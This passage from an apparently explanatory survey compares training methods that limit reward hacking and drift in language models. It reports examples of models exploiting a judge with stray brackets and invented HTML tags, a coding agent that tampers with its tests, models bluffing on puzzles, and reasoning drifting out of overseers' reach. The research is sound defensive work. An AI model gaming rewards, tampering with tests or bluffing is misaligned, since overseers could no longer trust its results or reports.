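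Finding the cause requires a second comparison, using several pairs of runs that start from the same checkpoint, train for the same length of time and differ only in whether the reward can be hacked. More misconduct in the hackable runs would suggest that the reward caused it, while equal changes in both would suggest that something else in training did. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition could then help identify which training pressures were responsible.

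Reading the model's reasoning is of limited help. On evaluations aimed at reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints both mentioned their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, although their sensitivity to beliefs about the grader differed greatly in the promise test. The reasoning can also become harder to read. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that training on verifiable rewards permits unlimited drift in the language of a model's reasoning, whereas supervised fine-tuning does not. In Koller's experiments, the drift appeared when a model learned kinds of reasoning that developers could not already elicit from the base model. Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits expected reward, so developers of the most capable models may have to give up some performance to keep the reasoning readable.

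Researchers can also look inside the network. In Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed models, a linear probe fitted before training still ranked derivable puzzles above underivable ones 92% to 99% of the time, so the distinction remained inside the models even though their answers no longer reflected it. But at its original cut-off, the probe classed 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable, matching the models' false answers. A developer who relied on that cut-off would often have concluded that a model was honestly mistaken when it was bluffing. Correcting the cut-off would have required new examples with known answers.

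## Methods that limit drift

Most methods for limiting drift keep the reward unchanged and restrict where training can move the policy. This may reduce changes in traits that the reward doesn't measure, but those traits remain unmeasured unless a method adds measurements for them.

### The KL penalty and why developers drop it

The KL penalty limits selection on the training prompts, but it has no direct hold on spillover to other prompts.

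Many developers of reasoning models now train without the KL penalty. *MiMo* (2025) reports that removing it let the policy improve further without making training unstable. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the same and adds that removal did not lead to overoptimisation. *GLM-5* (2026) describes dropping the penalty to speed up improvement. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports dropping it because the developers' two GPUs could not hold both the policy and the reference model. DeepSeek varies the penalty by subject, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) notes that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

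These developers were judging task scores and stability, which are weak evidence of a model's honesty or motives. Even on task scores, the evidence is mixed. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a small Qwen3 model averaged 53.4% on five maths tests after training with the penalty and 54.0% without it. But *SpatialThinker* (2025) reports that a model trained to reason about images did noticeably worse without the penalty, especially on questions about depth and distance.

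The penalty doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained against a judge model at five penalty strengths, from 0 to 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar hacking at all five strengths. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty works much like early stopping.

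### A chi-squared penalty on visited states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty and prove a guarantee for it. They compare how often the trained policy and a base policy visit each state and take each action there. If these frequencies are $\mu$ and $\mu_0$, the chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1\right].$$

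Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r > 0$ over what the base policy does. Write $\Delta J$ for a policy's gain in average reward over the base policy, and $\sigma$ for a reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

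The proof uses the fact that, in units of standard deviations, the proxy equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average of that error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

With $r = 0.8$, for example, a policy that gains one standard deviation of proxy reward at a $\chi^2$ of 1 gains at least half a standard deviation of true reward. At a $\chi^2$ of 4, the bound is −0.25, so true reward may have fallen.

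The chi-squared divergence differs from KL mainly in how it treats rare behaviour. If a policy raises an action's probability from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, but $\chi^2$ is about 100. The chi-squared penalty therefore prevents the exploit that Kwa and colleagues found with heavy-tailed rewards, provided the reward has finite variance. Raising the average reward by $k$ standard deviations then requires $\chi^2$ of at least $k^2$.

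Comparing visited states matters in long tasks because small changes in each action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. They then subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the trained policy's behaviour looks unusual. The table shows the true reward in four tasks, where higher is better.

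| | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 | – |

Most of the improvement seems to come from comparing states, since a KL penalty on visited states and actions did nearly as well on glucose (−48.9). In single-reply RLHF, where the reply is the only action, the two kinds of comparison are the same, and the advantage over KL was small. *SpatialThinker* reports that a chi-squared penalty did worse than no penalty on several kinds of question. Laidlaw and colleagues chose each method's penalty strength using the true reward, which a developer normally can't measure.

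The same inequality limits how much any trait can change, including traits that nobody measures. If 1% of the base policy's actions show a trait, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so a $\chi^2$ of 0.25 allows a rise of at most 5 percentage points. This limit applies only to the situations that training covers.

### Averaging the trained and initial weights

Developers can also wait until training ends and then move the weights part of the way back:

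$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-c)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + c\,\theta_{\text{trained}}$$

Unlike a penalty on the training prompts, this can reverse spillover to prompts that training never included. In the earlier model, learning to solve a maths problem 99% of the time lowered refusals of a harmful request from 99% to 71%. Moved halfway back, the model still solves the problem 91% of the time and refuses the request 94% of the time. It keeps most of the gain and loses most of the damage because both probabilities level off near 100%.

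Averaging is less effective against selection. If a policy has a separate logit for each output, moving halfway from a penalised optimum back to the initial parameters gives exactly the optimum for a penalty twice as strong. In the earlier example with four answers, this lowers the share of dishonest answers from 76% to 49%.

Unlike these two models, real networks are not linear in their weights, so averaging two good networks can produce one that is worse than either. For example, averaging a network with a copy whose hidden units are shuffled would probably ruin it, although the two compute the same function. Averaging a trained model with its own starting point is much safer, especially if training moved the weights only a little.

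### What closeness to the start cannot guarantee

All these methods use the starting model as the standard, so they preserve its faults as well as its strengths. If the reference policy already takes a shortcut in 10% of its answers, a policy that always takes it can diverge from the reference by only 2.3 nats. *ARMOR* (2026) describes this kind of collapse as a weakness of the usual KL penalty. In its experiments, the penalty failed to produce stable improvement even though the reference was the best model so far.

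A policy can also stay close to the reference policy token by token and still follow a different plan. Similarly, when training rewards a model for agreeing with the most common answer among its own samples, changing only the final answer tends to add less to the KL penalty than changing the reasoning that leads to it, because the penalty adds up over tokens (*Don't Peek at the Answer*, 2026). If each changed token adds 0.5 nats, changing a five-token answer adds 2.5 nats, while changing 500 tokens of reasoning adds 250.

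An agent may need only a few words to decide to cheat. Suppose a coding agent goes from tampering with its tests 1% of the time to 99%, and otherwise writes as before. The divergence is 4.5 nats, or 0.00045 nats per token over a 10,000-token task. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01, the penalty is 0.045. If honest work receives an average reward of 0.8 and tampering receives 1, the change raises the average reward by 0.196, more than four times the penalty.

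Some developers update the reference policy during training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes rewarding a model for short reasoning and periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one, so that the policy doesn't collapse in one large move. This limits how fast the policy drifts, but not how far. If each round of training reaches the penalised optimum, $n$ rounds with a fresh reference each time produce the same policy as one round with a penalty $n$ times weaker.

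### Steering towards flatter regions

That equivalence holds only at the optimum, which real training does not reach. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that resetting the reference raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on a summarisation task from 62% to 78%, which no fixed penalty strength matched. The paper attributes this to the path of training, because continuing after the reward levelled off moved the policy to flatter regions, where small changes to the weights affect the reward less.

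They argue that flat regions are safer because the reward model is more accurate there. If two nearly identical answers get very different scores, and true quality changes smoothly, at least one score must be wrong. A policy in a sharp region tends to produce such pairs. So they penalise the size of the gradient directly:

$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$$

One method penalises large gradients. It estimates the effect of the penalty by computing the gradient, taking a small trial step along it and computing the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows which direction makes the gradient grow, and the update moves away from that direction. This raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds taken to generate the outputs.

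The table gives win rates on general chat prompts, and accuracy on school maths problems when a small language model judged the answers during training.

| | Chat, 3B model | Maths, 0.5B model | Maths, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the 0.5B model learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The penalty clearly helped in these runs but not in the Llama experiment with a judge, so its value must depend on the set-up.

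The theory assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward. Maths answers fit neither assumption, since changing a single digit can make a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour regions that are flat but wrong. They know of no reward with such regions, but a test suite with a loophole that always works seems to produce one. If every attempt uses the loophole and earns a reward of 1, every advantage is zero, and so is the gradient. This may explain why, when Deng and colleagues planted a loophole, a gradient penalty only delayed the collapse, while projecting updates onto trusted directions prevented it for longer.

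### Discounting uncertain advantages

An error in the reward does the most harm when it reverses the sign of an advantage, because training then makes a bad output more likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of outputs whose advantage could easily have had the opposite sign.

A reward model usually computes its score as a weighted sum of internal features, $r = w \cdot h + b$. For each output $j$ in a group, let $A_j$ be its advantage and $d_j$ the distance between its features and the group's average. The smallest change to $w$ that can reverse the sign of the advantage has length

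$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{d_j}.$$

The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$, which moves it towards zero by $\varepsilon d_j$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $d_j = 1$, an advantage of 0.5 becomes 0.3. An advantage of 0.1 becomes −0.1, so training makes that output less likely instead of more likely. Outputs with unusual features therefore need a larger advantage to gain probability.

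On summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, ordinary training reached a win rate of 21% and the new method reached 60%. On chat prompts, ordinary training lowered the win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 38% to 27%, while the new method raised it to 49%. The advantage was small or absent in some other cases. On summarisation, the same Qwen model reached 66% with the new method and 67% with ordinary training. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its win rate under the gold reward model, so these figures are probably optimistic for all the methods.

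The method doesn't replace the KL penalty. With the penalty coefficient cut to 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without the correction. The correction also can't detect an error that the reward model makes confidently. If flattery raises the score by a wide margin, the advantage of a flattering response keeps its sign under small changes to $w$, and training reinforces the flattery almost as strongly as before.

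This method and the gradient penalty can both reduce selection caused by the reward model's less reliable scores, but neither adds information about what people want or reduces the number of unmeasured traits.

### Separate limits for separate rewards

Adding more rewards does not by itself reduce the number of directions in which a model can drift without changing its total reward, because developers usually add the rewards together. If a reply is described by 100 features, a weighted sum of six linear rewards is a single number and leaves 99 directions free. Holding each of the six rewards at its own target during training leaves at most about 94, provided that the six measure different things.

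Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) set target levels for rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards, one for overlap in wording with a real reply and one for matching its intent, such as asking or informing. They used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity as a stand-in for the true objective. Optimising either reward alone first raised this average and then lowered it. They call the reward level at which the average peaks that reward's proxy point. Because the rewards are correlated, the best pair of levels differed from the proxy points found separately.

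One version of their method looks for the policy closest to the start that holds every reward at its proxy point $\theta_i$. Each reward has a weight $\xi_i$, which training keeps adjusting:

$$\xi_i \leftarrow \xi_i + \eta\,(\theta_i - v_i)$$

Here $v_i$ is the policy's current average on that reward and $\eta$ is a step size. The weight rises while the reward is below its target and falls once the reward passes it. The weight can become negative, and training then pushes the reward back down. Moskovitz and colleagues report that their constrained methods improved evaluation performance.

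Finding the targets requires some access to the true objective, either across several complete runs or through repeated checks during a single run. Each constraint also controls only an average, so a policy can meet a target of 90% honesty by being honest on all 80 easy prompts and only half of 20 hard ones. If the honesty measure is faulty, the constraint can hold the measured score steady while actual honesty falls.

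### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Reward models are usually most accurate on outputs like those in their training data, which the policy gradually leaves behind. The direct remedy is to collect new human comparisons of the current policy's outputs, but this is slow and expensive. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old comparisons instead. They retrain the reward model with more weight on pairs that the current policy $\pi$ is likelier to produce:

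$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)\,\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

If both answers in a pair have become three times as likely, the pair counts nine times as much. With enough data and bounded weights, this weighting gives the best available reward model for the current policy's outputs. Training then continues with the new reward model, using the current policy as the new reference.

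After three such rounds, a 1-billion-parameter model had a 74% win rate on summarisation, compared with 63% for ordinary RLHF. When GPT-4.1 nano provided the preferences and the final judgements, the win rates were 70% and 57%.

The reweighting may account for only part of this gain. Very uneven weights make the estimate unreliable, so the researchers flattened them by raising each to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.014. With one run per method, ordinary training reached 59.6%, changing only the reference policy raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

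Reweighting can't show what people would think of a kind of answer missing from the old data, or add information about a trait that the original judges overlooked. New comparisons could do both, if the people making them notice the change. Labels from a model are a poor substitute, since retraining on the policy's outputs with such labels gave lower win rates than ordinary RLHF in three of the four settings that included both methods.

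### Checking a fix on the trained policy's outputs

Lamparth and colleagues prove that checking a reward model's new scores on a fixed set of answers, a check developers often make after correcting a bias, can't establish that the correction worked. They compare four cases with the same reward, correction, true objective and test answers, changing only the reference policy. With the first policy, the correction succeeds. With the second, it improves true quality but shifts another unwanted feature. With the third, it moves the bias without improving quality, and with the fourth, it overcorrects. Every statistic computed on the test answers is identical in all four cases, including those that use the true reward.

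The effect of removing a length term from a reward can depend on the reference policy. Suppose a reward equals quality plus length plus half of expressed confidence, with each feature measured in standard deviations. One policy's longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, and quality is uncorrelated with both features. The covariance of confidence with the reward is then $-0.5 + 0.5 = 0$, so light optimisation leaves confidence unchanged. Removing the length term raises the covariance to 0.5, and training starts to make the policy more confident. In a second policy, length and confidence are also uncorrelated, so the covariance is 0.5 with or without the length term.

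This resembles the case of the Llama model that became overconfident under a length penalty. At the strongest penalty, its average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens. Its average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, but its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Someone who checked only answer length would have judged the penalty a success.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a better check is sufficient to show that a correction has worked. Developers train one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then compare their outputs on the true objective and on every other unwanted feature they have listed. The correction passes if true quality rises and none of the other features changes. In practice, the researchers recommend short training runs or best-of-$n$ sampling from at least two reference policies, with length, confidence and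 sycophancy among the features tracked. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the evidence this check needs.

Tracking more features leaves fewer traits unmeasured, but it only detects drift without preventing it. If developers respond by adding each new feature to the reward, they create another proxy for training to exploit and have to check for drift again. The method also needs some measure of the true objective, which developers lack. Because it compares averages, it would miss a policy that became overconfident about medicine and equally underconfident about everything else.
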